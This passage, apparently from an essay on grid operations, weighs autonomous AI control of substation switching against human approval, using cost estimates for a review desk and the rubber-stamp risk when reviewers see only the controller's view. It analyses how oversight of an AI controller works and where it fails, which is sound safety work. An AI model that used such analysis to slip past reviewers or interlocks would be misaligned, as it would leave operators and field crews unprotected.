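During planned maintenance, a crew is already on site when the switching starts. A utility could therefore begin with jobs where a qualified switchman is standing by, has the authority to stop the controller, and can operate the breakers locally, as crews did in Ukraine. The switchman would see an arc or a half-open disconnector sooner than anyone in a control centre, but would not know whether a neighbouring line had just tripped, so the crew would still need someone to telephone for that information.

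### Speed, workload and distance from live equipment

Supporters of autonomy can point to events that are too fast for people. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that NERC has observed large customers cutting their demand, and power swinging back and forth, within seconds, leaving little or no time for a real-time response. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) describes events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load disappeared in seconds. NERC issued its highest level of alert about such loads in May 2026.

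These events show that human approval is too slow to help when a response is needed within seconds. But a language-model agent could easily be too slow as well, and fixed automatic schemes already handle such events, so these events are not a good reason to replace operators with an AI controller. In planned switching, by contrast, a job that takes an hour loses little if a person spends ten minutes reviewing it.

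The argument from speed is strongest for emergencies that last a few minutes. In the California cascade, for example, waiting for approval might have used up much of the 11 minutes in which a well-informed controller could have helped. A utility could reasonably let an AI controller act alone in such emergencies if the controller were limited to actions it could reverse, such as changing a generator's output, and a conventional program simulated each action first.

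Overloaded operators are a more common problem. Suppose a storm produces 120 switching decisions an hour for three operators, and each decision takes three minutes. The operators can make 60 an hour, so the queue grows by 60 an hour, and a request that arrives after two hours waits another two. An autonomous controller could clear the queue, but the operators could also keep up if the controller only prepared plans for them to approve. If checking a plan took a minute, they could approve 180 an hour.

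The workload argument therefore supports AI planning more than it supports removing human approval, although a one-minute check in a storm will miss more errors than a ten-minute check on a quiet day. Stewart and colleagues also cite a RAND study which found that operators' decisions can become misaligned when only some of them have AI assistance. A utility that automated storm switching before its neighbours would have to plan for this.

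Autonomy might also keep people away from live equipment, but most of that benefit comes from motorised switches, cameras and robots. An arc at a remotely operated disconnector injures nobody if the site is empty, whether a person or an AI model sent the command. The control-centre operators an AI controller would replace already work far from live equipment.

### What human approval costs and what it catches

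The fleet's 50,000 jobs a year come to about 137 a day. Reviewing every plan for ten minutes would take about 23 hours a day, so one desk staffed around the clock could nearly cover 500 substations, with help on busy mornings. Staffing it takes about five people. At $200,000 each, including overheads, the cost is $1 million a year, or $2,000 per substation.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the controller and on how alert the reviewers are. After a year with no dangerous sequences, the statistical upper limit for the fleet was three a year. Suppose that is the true rate, reviewers catch half of them, and one in ten of those caught would have killed someone. The desk would then prevent about one death every seven years, at a cost of roughly $7 million over that period. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses,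 so the desk would be worth keeping.

If the controller were ten times safer, the cost would be about $70 million per death prevented, and the desk would have to be justified by the blackouts it avoided. If the reviewers caught only one dangerous sequence in ten, the cost would be about $33 million. All these inputs are guesses, but a trial with planted errors could measure how many the reviewers catch, and the rest of the safety case already has to estimate how often the controller is dangerous.

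Critics of human approval also argue that a nominal reviewer can be worse than none. Engineers may accept a weaker interlock because an operator checks the plans, and the operator may approve a plan because they expect the interlock to stop anything bad. Under NERC's rule, the certified operator keeps ultimate responsibility even if the plans arrive too quickly to read. A utility that keeps human approval should therefore limit how many plans each reviewer handles and design the interlocks as if there were no reviewer.

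Reviewers are also of little use if they see only what the controller sees, as the Ohio and Florida failures suggest. They add most protection by consulting a separate source, such as a camera or the crew leader by telephone. This suggests keeping human approval longest for steps such as energising a transformer after maintenance, where a call to check that everyone is clear and the earths are off takes a few minutes, and closing the breaker on a worker cannot be undone. A tap change that the voltage regulator already makes by itself needs no such call.
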